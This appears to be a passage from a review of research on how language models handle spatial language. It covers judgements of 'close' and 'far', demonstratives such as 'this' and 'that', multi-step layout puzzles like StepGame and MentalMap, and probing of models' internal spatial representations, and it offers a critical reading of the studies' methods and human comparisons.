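1. Turn every answer into a label. "Yes" to "close" and "no" to "far" both label a pair as close. In multiple choice, the chosen ward takes the word used in the question.
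2. Draw two smoothed curves, one showing how the distances labelled "close" are spread and one for those labelled "far".
3. Take the distance at which the curves cross.

| Model | Boundary, yes/no | Boundary, multiple choice | Multiple choice ÷ 47.76 km | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 km | 43.2 km | 0.90 | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 20.9 km | 44.0 km | 0.92 | 37% |
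| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 20.8 km | 56.4 km | 1.18 | 51% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 19.7 km | 28.1 km | 0.59 | 45% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.4 km | 45.1 km | 0.94 | 34% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 7.5 km | 44.4 km | 0.93 | 34% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.9 km | 43.7 km | 0.91 | 33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.7 km | 44.9 km | 0.94 | 35% |

In the yes/no questions, most models had a boundary far below 47.76 km. In the multiple-choice questions, Radouane and colleagues report that all the models clustered at about 0.92 to 0.94 of that figure, but two of the Mistral models are well outside this range. The researchers suggest that the three named wards act as anchors, moving the model's boundary towards the scale of the data.

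The crossing point may instead come from how the researchers chose the options. Each "close" question offered one ward within 47.76 km and two beyond it, while each "far" question offered two within and one beyond. Suppose a model guesses at random on 300 questions of each kind. It will label about 100 wards within the cut-off and 200 beyond it as "close", and about 200 within and 100 beyond as "far". The "far" curve will then be higher at short distances and the "close" curve higher at long ones, so they will cross near 47.76 km even though the model has shown no grasp of either word. The six models with boundaries between 0.90 and 0.94 got only 33% to 38% of these questions right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

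The yes/no boundaries are more informative, except for the two smallest Qwen models. Those two almost never got both a question and its opposite right, so they must have given much the same answer whether the question said "close" or "far". The other six switched from "close" to "far" somewhere between 17 and 32 km. When Radouane and colleagues moved the answer key's cut-off to each model's own boundary, Llama's score on the yes/no questions rose from 62% to 70%. Some of that gain may be automatic, since a lower cut-off makes "far" the right answer more often. But part of what looked like ignorance of distances may have been a stricter use of "close".

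The researchers collected no human judgements, so we don't know whether people would be as strict. *GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi-Alli, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, used quite different cut-offs. It counted wards as "near" up to 5 km apart, "close" from 5 to 25 km, "far" from 25 to 80 km and "distant" beyond that. A model that calls two wards 30 km apart "far" would be correct under these cut-offs but wrong under the other study's.

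People's boundaries move, so a moving boundary isn't a fault in itself. For places in the United States, where the study's cut-off was 1,637 km, the yes/no boundary of Mistral 7B v0.3 rose from 20 to 345 km. People's boundaries would presumably rise too. A shift caused only by the question format would be harder to defend, and accuracy in one format would then be weak evidence of what a model takes "close" to mean. The study doesn't establish such a shift, given how its multiple-choice options worked.

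The models may also have been too weak for the question. In another test, the prompt gave the distance in kilometres and defined "close" as 47.76 km or less, so the distance questions only required comparing two numbers. Yes/no accuracy still mostly stayed around 50%.

### Within reach

Linguists call "this" and "that" demonstratives. Which one a speaker uses depends on how far away the object is, so the same object can be "this" to one person and "that" to another. The meaning of "left" can also depend on who is speaking.

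In 2023, the psychologist Kenny Coventry and colleagues published the largest experiment on how people choose between "this" and "that", with 874 speakers of 29 languages. Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) describe its method, known as the memory game, in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*. Participants sit at a long table for what they believe is a memory test. They point at a disk and name it with three words, such as "that black cross". The experimenter records whether they say "this" or "that", which is the real purpose of the game.

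Watanabe and colleagues also report how far the human answers were from an even split between the words. These figures imply roughly the following shares:

| Distance of the disk | English speakers saying "this" | Chinese speakers saying *zhè* ("this") |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50 cm | 72% | 96% |
| 150–175 cm | 17% | 15% |
| 275–300 cm | 9% | 3% |

Speakers of both languages use the near word most of the time only when the disk is close enough to touch. Coventry and colleagues attribute such patterns to constraints on action that all people share, the obvious one being how far they can reach. But English speakers still said "that" for more than a quarter of the disks nearest to them, so "that" doesn't have to mean "out of reach".

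Some languages have three words where English has "this" and "that". Japanese speakers mostly moved from *kono* to *sono* to *ano* as the disk got further away, while Korean speakers already used their far word, *jeo*, at the middle distance. In Japanese, Korean and Finnish, the listener's position also affects which word speakers choose.

### Three plates of fruit

Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, used only text to test how models understand "this" and "that", rather than which word they choose. In one of the five scenes, Ava and Irie stand at opposite sides of a long table with three plates of fruit on it. The reader plays Ava. One of the two tells the other to eat "this" or "that" plate of fruit, and the fruit on it is eaten. The reader then says where fruit remains: (1) at Ava's end, (2) at Irie's end, (3) halfway between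 them, or (4) all of the above. More than one option may apply.

If Ava says "this plate", the fruit near her should be gone, leaving 2 and 3. If she says "that plate", the fruit near Irie should be gone, leaving 1 and 3. When Irie speaks, the answers swap.

The study had 320 participants, half English speakers and half Chinese speakers, who gave 6,400 responses. Separate groups took surveys with different wordings, such as "my plate" or "this plate of mine". Only 40 people per language saw "this" and "that" without a pronoun, so the main comparison uses 1,600 responses from 80 people.

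English speakers gave the expected answer 76.5% of the time when they themselves said "this", and 81.5% when they said "that". When the other person spoke, this fell to 62.5% and 64%. Chinese speakers did equally well whoever was speaking, but they split almost evenly over "that". They gave the expected answer about 85% of the time for *zhè* and only about 53% for *nà* ("that"). (In discussing "that" as said by the reader, the paper's prose attaches the percentages to the wrong answers. Its table must be right, because only the table's figures reproduce the paper's own symmetry scores.)

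Wang and colleagues conclude that English speakers distinguish near from far reliably but have trouble taking another person's viewpoint, while Chinese speakers show the opposite pattern. They link this to a theory that English speakers tend to state things explicitly and Chinese speakers rely more on shared context. For example, an English recipe lists 200 grams of sugar where a Chinese one may list "an appropriate amount".

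There are reasons to doubt both halves of that conclusion. In the survey with "my" and "your", about 19% of the English answers were still the wrong way round when the other person spoke, compared with about 2% of the Chinese ones. If Irie says "Eat my plate", distance can't explain why someone would think she means Ava's, so some of the English participants had probably lost track of who was speaking.

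The even split over *nà* is also hard to reconcile with the memory game, in which Chinese speakers almost never used *nà* for something within reach. Choosing a word and interpreting one are different tasks, but people may also be less sure of distances in a written scene than at a real table.

### What "all of the above" means

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max the same questions, ten times each. They compared the answers with people's in two ways.

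The first was a chi-square test, which compares how often each answer occurred with how often it would have occurred if people and models answered alike. The ordinary version assumes that answers are independent, which isn't true when one person can tick two options, so the Rao–Scott version reduces the result to compensate. People and models differed significantly on most questions (*p* < 0.05), and the main exception was "this" said by the reader.

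A significance test doesn't show how large a difference is, so they also calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each answer among people and from a model, and *M* is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* ÷ *M*)

Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no answer in common score 1. The reported averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.66.

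Gemini's English answers when Ava says "that" show how such a score can arise. People answered "1 and 3" 81.5% of the time and "2 and 3" 18.5%. Gemini answered "1 and 3" only 10% of the time, "1" alone 48% and "all of the above" 42%. The divergence is 0.77 when calculated on whole answers. But "1" alone also implies that the plate near Irie is gone, and differs from "1 and 3" only in leaving out the middle plate. If the two count as the same answer, the divergence drops to 0.32. For comparison, the divergence between English and Chinese speakers on this question is only 0.08.

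The next table groups the answers in this way. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that fit the expected plate, then the percentage that fit the plate at the other end. The table leaves out Qwen3 Max, whose published percentages often don't add up to 100.

| | Reader says "this" | Reader says "that" | Other says "this" | Other says "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 76.5 / 18 | 81.5 / 18.5 | 62.5 / 37 | 64 / 34 |
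| Chinese speakers | 85 / 11 | 52.5 / 44.5 | 86 / 10 | 53.5 / 45 |
| GPT-5.1, English | 80 / 0 | 54 / 0 | 70 / 0 | 36 / 0 |
| GPT-5.1, Chinese | 80 / 2 | 38 / 2 | 72 / 0 | 52 / 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 64 / 0 | 58 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 38 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chinese | 68 / 0 | 62 / 2 | 40 / 2 | 44 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, English | 48 / 0 | 38 / 6 | 62 / 16 | 36 / 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Chinese | 54 / 16 | 20 / 14 | 0 / 60 | 12 / 6 |
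| DeepSeek V3.1, English | 38 / 2 | 0 / 6 | 10 / 4 | 8 / 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Chinese | 18 / 12 | 10 / 16 | 10 / 10 | 12 / 14 |

Most of the remaining model answers were "all of the above", which people almost never chose. This answer is wrong, because three plates can't remain after someone has eaten one, but it doesn't show which plate the model took "that" to mean. Wang and colleagues take it as evidence that the models don't grasp the contrast between near and far, arguing that options 1 and 2 exclude each other. But "that" could mean the middle plate, and if someone has eaten that one, the fruit near Ava and the fruit near Irie are both left. DeepSeek gave "1 and 2" in about 40% of its English answers in three of the four conditions.

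When GPT-5.1 and Gemini did give an answer that pointed to one end of the table, it was the expected end at least 93% of the time, in both languages and from both viewpoints. People were much less consistent. The results therefore don't support the claim that these two models fail to understand the contrast, though DeepSeek's answers fit that claim much better.

Models may have answered "all of the above" because the prompt gave "The answer is: 1, 2, 3, 4" as the reply format and they copied the whole list. A preliminary comparison of prompts suggests that this wasn't the main cause. Excluding Qwen, the models chose option 4 in 41% of answers without the template and 42% with it. The wording of the request mattered more for some models. In English, replacing "this" and "that" with "my" and "your" cut Claude's average share of such answers from 39% to 12%, while Gemini's stayed at about 48%.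 Claude's drop suggests that uncertainty about the plate contributed.

The answers also seem unstable. In the preliminary comparison, Gemini chose option 4 in only 7% of its English answers with the same template. In the main results, it chose option 4 at least 30% of the time in every English condition.

Wang and colleagues also report that models answer much the same way in both languages and default to English habits. That fits Gemini, their example, but not Claude. When the other person said "this", 62% of Claude's English answers matched the expected plate, but none of its Chinese answers did. People showed the opposite pattern, with Chinese speakers doing better than English speakers on this question. It is safer to conclude that none of the four models in the table reproduced the human difference, which may itself be partly a product of the surveys.

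### The same words with pictures

Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, showed participants a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four identical objects. Participants played one of the two and chose among four messages, which combined "I prefer" or "You prefer" with "this one" or "that one". The 120 English speakers got 83% right. GPT-4o, the best of seven models, got 70.2%, where guessing would get 25%. When "mine" and "yours" replaced "this one" and "that one", people scored 93% and the best model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 85.7%.

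The 83% is probably closer to the highest score people could be expected to get than to a measure of human error. The answer key accepted only "this one" for the nearest object and "that one" for the furthest, yet people in the memory game often said "that" for things right in front of them. In a separate rating task, Dong and colleagues found that suitability ratings for "this" fell more sharply with distance than ratings for "that".

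The models had an advantage, because their prompts stated in words which objects were near the speaker and which were far. When Dong and colleagues removed these words, only GPT-4o did clearly worse, so the other models had probably made little use of them. When told to reason step by step about who was speaking and where the object was, the models did almost as well as people on "mine" and "yours". They improved only a little on "this" and "that", mostly because they made fewer mistakes with "I" and "you".

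Watanabe and colleagues recreated the memory game with computer-generated pictures of a disk at 25 cm, 1.5 m and 2.75 m. They tested four open models, two from Google's Gemma 3 series and two from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL series, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For each picture, they recorded the probability each model gave to each demonstrative and compared it with Coventry's human data. Their measure is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives higher numbers than Wang and colleagues' measure, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

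Of the 15 combinations of model and language with enough data, only two matched people's choices more closely than an even split between the words would. One was Qwen3-VL 32B in Chinese, which scored 0.37, where lower is closer, against 0.42 for the even split. It did better because it strongly favoured *nà* at all three distances, which matches people at 1.5 and 2.75 m but not at 25 cm, where they almost always say *zhè*. In Japanese, people move from one word to the next across three words as distance increases, but the same model preferred *kono* at every distance and the other three models preferred *sono*.

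These models are small, and many had trouble with the pictures. Watanabe and colleagues counted only the trials in which the model named the colour and shape correctly, which left Gemma 3 4B with 12 of 60 pictures in Japanese. A failure to shift from "this" to "that" may therefore reflect trouble interpreting the pictures as much as poor knowledge of the words. A text version that stated the distance would separate the two explanations. The study also used only one prompt.

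"Here" and "there" have received less attention. According to Watanabe and colleagues, most tests of how language models handle pointing words have used ones that refer to parts of a conversation, like "that" in "That's a good point". Almost all the models did worse than people on PUB, a 2024 set of questions about language in context that includes some on pointing words. Dong and colleagues mention a 2021 study of verbs of motion that depend on viewpoint, like "come" and "go". It found that models represented the speaker's perspective differently from people. Neither study measured how large an area models take "here" to cover, which can range from a chair to a country.

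## Can models combine many spatial statements into one layout?

People rarely describe a place in a single sentence. A listener usually hears several statements and has to fit them together. Suppose someone describes a village as it looks on a map:

- The school is to the right of the church.
- The bakery is above the school.
- The bank is above and to the left of the bakery.
- The café is to the left of the bank.

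You can work out where the café is relative to the church by putting the church at (0, 0) on a grid, treating each statement as a step of one square, and adding up the steps.

| Statement | Step (right, up) | Position reached |
|---|---|---|
| school right of church | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| bakery above school | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| bank above and left of bakery | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| café left of bank | (−1, 0) | (−1, 2) |

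The café is one square left of the church and two above it, so the answer is "above and to the left".

A single misreading can make the answer wrong. If a model reads the last statement backwards and puts the bank to the left of the café, the café lands at (1, 2) and the answer becomes "above and to the right". But if the model reads only the first statement backwards, the café lands at (−3, 2), which is still above and to the left. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model read every statement correctly.

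The method also works only if every step is the same length, as StepGame assumes. If the distances can differ, as in a real village, we can conclude only that the café is higher up the map than the church. Rizvi and colleagues built two variants of StepGame that drop this assumption, one with points and one with objects that have a size.

### From two sentences to ten

Jason Weston and colleagues included two early tests of combining spatial statements in bAbI, a collection of simple reasoning tasks from 2015. One had yes-or-no questions about positions, which a model could answer from one or two sentences, and the other had questions about finding routes. In 2021, Roshanak Mirzaee and colleagues published SpartQA, a set of questions about descriptions of pictures. People wrote some of the questions and a program generated the rest. SpartQA's successor, SpartUN, covers 16 relations, including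 contact and distance.

For StepGame (2022), Zhengxiang Shi, Qiang Zhang and Aldo Lipani generated chains of one to ten statements using eight directions, with wording collected from crowdworkers. A harder version adds irrelevant statements that branch off the chain.

Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked the test's 214 sentence patterns and found errors in 14. Several had the two objects the wrong way round, and another put an object at 10 o'clock when the answer key had it at the lower left. These errors affected about 8% of the one-step questions and 54% of the ten-step ones, or 74% when those included irrelevant statements. A model that read every sentence correctly would therefore have lost more marks on longer questions, so some of the apparent decline in accuracy with length came from errors in the test.

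The number of steps can also overstate how much reasoning a question requires. McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) note in *DecompSR* that chains in earlier datasets could contain loops. If a chain returns to an object it has already mentioned, a solver can skip the steps in between, so a "ten-step" question may need only five or six.

For SpaRC, Rizvi and colleagues used a program to write step-by-step solutions to SpartUN and StepGame questions, and trained versions of Llama 2 on them. This raised the models' F1 scores, which penalise both wrong and missing relations, by 7 to 32 points. Without such training, all the models they tested did poorly, though larger ones did better.

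### Leaving the adding to a program

In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023), Yang, Ishay and Lee used GPT-3 to translate the text into logical facts and a logic program to work out the answer. For example, "J is at O's 6 o'clock" becomes below(J, O). GPT-3 alone scored 66% on bAbI's position questions, or 71% when it wrote out its steps. With the logic program, it scored 100%.

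On StepGame's ten-step questions, the combination scored 88.3%, and Yang and colleagues attributed nearly all the remaining errors to errors in the data. They seem to have been right, because when Li and colleagues corrected the sentences, the same method made only two errors in 1,000 questions, both of them mistranslations by GPT-3. When they replaced GPT-3 with a program that looked up each sentence pattern, there were no errors.

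This is good evidence that GPT-3 could interpret StepGame's direction phrases, but not that it could combine them, because the program did that. Translation is also easier in StepGame than in ordinary English, since StepGame has a fixed set of sentence patterns and a single viewpoint. Outside StepGame, translating "the ball is to the left of the car" first requires working out whose left the speaker meant.

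Li and colleagues also had GPT models solve the whole problem themselves. Their prompt divided each step into finding the next relevant statement, translating it into a direction, and updating the coordinates. With a method that also explored several possible chains, GPT-4's accuracy stayed around 90% even as the chains got longer. In *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024), the same three researchers report that GPT-4 did very well when the prompt supplied the chain of reasoning. Its main difficulty seems to have been the non-spatial task of finding the next link among shuffled sentences.

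### A hundred steps

McPheat and colleagues extended the chains to 100 steps. Their program takes a random walk on a grid and never visits the same place twice, so the stated number of steps is the true one. It then describes each step with one of about 20 sentences for that direction. It can also shuffle the sentences, add irrelevant ones, rename the objects, replace the direction words with invented ones, or write in Hindi or Swedish instead of English. The published set has more than five million questions, and a separate logic program checked the answers.

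The tested models had trouble with longer chains and with invented direction words, even though worked examples in the prompt introduced the new words. Changing the language or the object names affected them less. This suggests that the models could recognise familiar directions in many wordings but were less able to apply the same rules to invented words or across longer chains.

Length matters because small errors add up. A model that handles 99% of steps correctly will get through ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but through a hundred only 37% of the time. Its accuracy should fall less than that, though, because it can often misread a statement and still give the right answer. One misread statement moves the end point by at most two squares horizontally and two vertically, and after a hundred random steps the end point is usually farther than that from the start.

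The guess rate probably changes with chain length as well. After one step, all eight directions should be about equally likely. After a hundred, the end point is rarely level with the start or directly above or below it, so nearly every answer is a diagonal. Unless the designers balanced the answers, always answering "above and to the left" would be right almost a quarter of the time. A score of 25% would then be twice the guess rate on the shortest chains and close to it on the longest.

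A reasoning model could keep a running total, as a program does. GPT-5.2 correctly answered every two-step compass question in QSTRBench. A chain of a hundred steps would also test whether the model could keep track of where it is in a long text.

### Grids, rings and trees

*Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (Yamada, Bao and colleagues, 2023) described walks instead of fixed scenes. In one example, someone starts at an apple, moves up to a banana, right to an orange, down to a grape, and then left. A model has to recognise that the path closes a loop to know that the last move leads back to the apple.

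The main test used eight moves on a square grid of nine points, a ring of 12 points, a triangular grid and a honeycomb of hexagons. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 had to answer without any explanation. The researchers gave some of the same questions to people online.

| Shape | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 90% | 69% |
| Ring | 78% | 22% |
| Triangular grid | 58% | 20% |
| Honeycomb | 41% | 5% |

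A random choice among the eight objects would be right 12.5% of the time. If the square grid is colored like a chessboard, each move changes the color, so only four of the objects are possible after eight moves, and a clever guesser could be right 25% of the time. GPT-4 did much better than 25% on the square grid, but worse than random guessing on the honeycomb, where it often named the first object on the path.

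The shapes ranked in the same order of difficulty for people and GPT-4. Yamada and colleagues suggest that both are more familiar with squares, which appear in tables and city streets, and that honeycombs are hard to describe in words. Rotating the square grid by 45 degrees only lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 71% to 66%, so having two straight axes may have helped more than the words "up" and "left".

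In another version, the prompt listed the nine objects row by row before the walk began. GPT-4's wrong answers were unusually often three or six places from the correct object in the list, which is one or two rows up or down. If it had treated the objects as a plain list, it should mostly have confused neighbouring ones. Yamada and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 captured some of the two-dimensional structure. That is plausible, but a model that treated "down" as "three places further on" would make the same errors whenever it miscounted the moves.

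The order of the description also mattered. GPT-4 scored 57% when the prompt listed the objects row by row, 50% when it listed them in random order with coordinates, and 44% when it followed a path that snaked back and forth. Adding coordinates to the snaking path raised the score to 53%. All four descriptions are equally complete, so a model that had built a reliable layout should have scored about the same on each.

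GPT-4 had even more trouble working out the size of a map. After reading about a walk that covered every point of a rectangle, it gave the right height and width for 61% of the 3 by 4 rectangles but only 0.5% of the 2 by 12 ones.

The researchers also tried family trees, with questions such as who the cousin of the moped was. GPT-4 got about half of these right, better than on a ring but worse than on a square grid of the same size. The weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, did better on trees than on squares, so they could follow some relations through several steps.

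### A hundred houses in eight languages

MentalMap, the benchmark of household scenes by Pan and colleagues, is closer to everyday description. It uses 100 computer-generated houses and 39 kinds of task arranged in six levels. The table gives average scores across all eight languages for three of the 13 models.

| Level | Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
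| 0 | facts about single objects | 72% | 78% | 69% |
| 1 | relations to one piece of furniture | 85% | 96% | 83% |
| 2 | combining several objects | 37% | 36% | 38% |
| 3 | changing viewpoint | 21% | 22% | 14% |
| 4 | tracking changes after actions | 43% | 61% | 41% |
| 5 | writing out the scene as a graph (partial credit) | 63% | 84% | 72% |

Pan and colleagues emphasise the low scores at level 3, which they call a universal cliff. They write that whenever a model scored above 40% in a language at level 0, it scored less than half as much in that language at level 3. Their figures include at least three exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B in Korean, which scored 41% at level 0 and 29% at level 3.

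For the three models in the table, the largest drop comes earlier, between levels 1 and 2, when they have to combine several objects instead of dealing with one piece of furniture. The levels use different questions and scoring, so the sizes of the drops aren't strictly comparable. But reading the sentences can't have been the main obstacle, because when Pan and colleagues replaced the prose with structured text, the three models scored at least 95% at level 0 and still only 39% to 51% at level 2.

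The eight languages are English, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, German, Arabic and Thai. Compared with English, models averaged about 25 percentage points lower in Arabic, 20 points lower in Thai and around 10 points lower in the other languages. Pan and colleagues attribute these gaps to how much text in each script the models had trained on. That explanation fits the results better than one based on frames of reference, because they class Spanish and German with English as relative-frame languages, yet models scored lower in both than in English.

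The viewpoint scores may also be unreliable. When DeepSeek answered directly in English, it averaged 10% across the five viewpoint tasks, nearly all of it from a 50% score on one yes-or-no task. SmolLM2, the smallest model, got this task completely right in Arabic and Thai and almost completely wrong in every other language. That would happen if the correct answer was always the same and the model always gave the same reply within a language.

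The human pilot, in which people scored 0% on viewpoint questions, also included the yes-or-no task. According to Pan and colleagues, people skipped only other kinds of question, so they must have answered the yes-or-no questions and got every one wrong, in all eight languages. The most likely explanation is a fault in the answer key or the scoring.

### Naming objects and placing them

At level 5, a model has to list the objects in a scene and state which object contains which. Pan and colleagues scored the two parts separately. In English, Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score was 87% for objects and 53% for containment. The scores were 99% and 78% for Gemma 3 27B, and 97% and 88% for GPT-4o.

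Part of this gap is automatic, since a model can't place an object correctly without also naming it and its container. Qwen3.5-Flash had almost no gap, scoring 99% on objects and 98% on their places. The graphs record only containment. A model could produce a perfect graph without encoding whether the fridge is to the left or right of the sink, so a high score at this level doesn't show that it represents the room's layout.

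At level 2, asking models to write out their steps raised Gemma 3 27B's English score by 18 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 16, though a few models did slightly worse. At level 5, it lowered most models' scores because they stopped following the required format. Mistral 7B produced valid output 70% of the time when it answered directly, but only 7% of the time when it wrote out its steps first. Pan and colleagues prompted ordinary models to think step by step and left models with built-in reasoning for later work.

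Pan and colleagues based another test on *The influence of language on spatial reasoning*, a human study which found that reading habits affect how people word conclusions and combine premises. They recorded which of two objects each model used as the reference object. In English, Spanish and German, every model more often used the one they call the target. They report margins of 19 to 34 percentage points, but their table shows margins from about 1 to 34.

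The important comparison was with Arabic, which people read from right to left. The scoring program couldn't classify most of the Arabic answers, and for many models it classified none. Even in the three European languages, it left about two-thirds of the answers unclassified. The test therefore can't show whether models share the human effect.

### Who sits across from Mary?

*Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 1* (Qin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes SpaCE2025, a competition with layout puzzles in Chinese and English. In one, four people sit in a booth, two on each side of a table. Mary is on Robert's right, and Jason is on James's right. To find who sits across from Mary, a model has to account for the two sides facing each other, which puts James's right on Robert's left. Jason therefore sits across from Robert, and James sits across from Mary. Other puzzles seat people around a hexagon,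 facing in or out, or arrange things in three levels and two columns.

All the teams had to start from the same small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without further training, it solved 23% of the Chinese puzzles and 30% of the English ones. The winning team, from China University of Petroleum, trained it to represent the positions mathematically, which raised those scores to 87% and 83%. On average, the top six teams' models scored lowest on the hexagon puzzles, and they scored lower when a puzzle included compass directions.

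The untrained model's scores may be too low. The prompt said that every puzzle had more than one correct answer, but some had only one, and a model got no credit unless it chose exactly the right set.

Seven of the 12 teams did better in Chinese and five in English, so neither language was clearly easier. The winning model's success on Chinese puzzles correlated only moderately (0.47) with its success on the English puzzles about the same scenes. If it had built the same layout from both descriptions, the correlation should have been stronger. Qin and colleagues conclude that spatial ability in one language doesn't simply carry over to another.

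The competition also tested whether models could spot Chinese sentences that made no spatial sense. They caught 71% of those with an unsuitable spatial word, as in a village "inside the moon", but only 29% of those that contradicted themselves. A reader can notice an odd phrase on its own but has to combine statements to notice a contradiction.

In *Do Large Language Models have Spatial Cognitive Abilities?*, Wu and Guo tested eight popular models on topological, directional and distance relations, using 24 typical scenes. The models, probably from around 2024, averaged 33.25%, and better prompts raised this to 53.90%. In a separate article submitted in December 2024, *Research on Evaluation Standards for Spatial Cognitive Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Wu and Guo still noted a lack of systematic evaluation. Because prompts alone added more than 20 points, the lower figure partly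 reflects how they asked the questions. The average also doesn't show how well the best model did.

### How fair are the comparisons with people?

Three of these studies tested people as well as models, under quite different conditions.

| Study | People | Time | Paper | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues | 18, after excluding 5 | 30 minutes for 14 questions | not stated | answered without explanation |
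| Pan and colleagues | at least 3 per language | no limit | not allowed | answered directly or with written steps |
| Qin and colleagues | about 10 per task | not stated | not stated | trained on similar puzzles |

We can't use Pan and colleagues' pilot to compare people with models. Besides the suspicious zeros, people and models answered different mixes of questions, because the researchers deliberately weighted the people's sample towards harder ones. People's score of 41% at level 4 (tracking changes), which looks no better than the models' scores in the table above, comes from that harder sample.

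Yamada and colleagues' results support the claim that people outperformed the 2023 version of GPT-4 when it had to answer immediately. People had about two minutes per question and worked on their own computers, so some may have sketched the path. The researchers excluded anyone who got more than one of four easy check questions wrong. Since these questions included triangles and hexagons, the rule may have removed people who found the shapes hard as well as people who weren't paying attention. With a looser rule that excluded only one person, the overall human score fell from 67% to 62%, still more than twice GPT-4's 29%.

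Qin and colleagues offer the most direct comparison, because people and models answered the same questions. People solved 97% of the Chinese puzzles and 93% of the English ones, while the winning model solved 87% and 93%. These percentages are consistent with about 30 puzzles per language, in which case the model solved three fewer Chinese puzzles than people did. But the competing teams had 2,000 training puzzles in each language, so the result shows what a small model can learn to do, not what it could do before training.

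Whether people can use paper may matter more than anything else in the table. Anyone who sketches the village can see where the café is, however many statements there are. People should therefore be allowed paper when they are compared with a model that writes down coordinates as it goes, but not when the model must answer at once.

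## Do models represent space internally, and is text enough to learn it from?

When a model correctly gives a café's position relative to a church, it may have built an internal layout of the places or used a shortcut. To find out which, researchers have to look at the numbers inside the model.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list in one layer after another before it predicts the next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 3,072 numbers and there are 28 layers. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact, such as an object's position, from one of these lists. Researchers build one in three steps:

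1. Give the model many sentences that describe known positions, and save the activations from one layer.
2. Find the weights that best predict the positions from the activations. In a linear probe, each predicted coordinate is just a weighted sum of the numbers in the list.
3. Test the formula on sentences that played no part in step 2.

In symbols, step 2 chooses the matrix *W* that minimizes ‖*Y* − *AW*‖², where each row of *A* holds the activations for one sentence and the corresponding row of *Y* holds the position.

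In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark made this kind of test well known by using linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of real places out of Llama 2 models.

### The right position behind a wrong answer

A successful probe shows that a model's internal activations contain spatial information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, even though the hand doesn't use that information.

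*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias in Multimodal Large Language Model Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding an extra spatial option to a question led seven models that process images to choose the wrong relation. A probe trained on questions the models had answered correctly could still recover the true relation from their activations on the questions they got wrong, with 99.8% average accuracy. When the researchers retrained the probe on shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to chance on new scenes, so memorisation alone can't explain the original result.

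To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the answer. One method, called steering, adds a direction to them:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original list, *v* is the direction that stands for a relation such as "above", and α sets the strength of the push. Another method, patching, copies in activations from a run on a different sentence. A third, ablation, removes part of the list. If the model relies on the position, its answers should change to match the new position, and an equally large change to something unrelated should have little effect.

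### Is "right" the reverse of "left"?

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Llama 3.2 3B represents "left", "above" and "in front" as three directions at right angles in the space of its activations. "Right" should then be the reverse of "left", and "above and to the left" should be the sum of "above" and "left".

The test sentences, such as "The cup is above the table", combined 61 household nouns with six relations. Linear probes identified the relation perfectly in all three layers tested. But the sentences contain the relation words themselves, such as "above", so a probe would do just as well if the activations recorded only which words had appeared.

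The angles between the directions are more informative. An angle of 0 degrees means a perfect match with the claim, and 90 degrees means no relation at all. These are the results for layer 24, before and after the researchers reduced the space to a few dimensions:

| Comparison | All dimensions | Few dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| "right" with the reverse of "left" | 15° | 5° |
| "below" with the reverse of "above" | 63° | 12° |
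| "behind" with the reverse of "in front" | 84° | 6° |
| four diagonals, such as "above and right", with the sum of their parts (average) | 67° | 6° |

(The paper doesn't mention reversing one direction in each pair, but its figures support the claim only if the researchers did so.)

Only "left" and "right" come close to being opposites before the reduction, and the reduction can create opposites because it keeps the dimensions along which the directions differ most and drops the others. For example, if "in front" is (1, 1) and "behind" is (−1, 1), where the second number is something the two words share, the directions are at right angles. Dropping the second number leaves 1 and −1, which are exact opposites. The 6 degrees for "behind" is therefore weak evidence that the model itself treats the two words as opposites. The shared part needn't be a flaw, since both words concern depth.

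The result for diagonals has another possible explanation. If the phrase for a diagonal contains both "above" and "right", its activations would look roughly like the sum of those for the two words even if they encoded only the words and not the direction. A test with "at two o'clock" would avoid this problem, because the phrase gives the direction without using either word.

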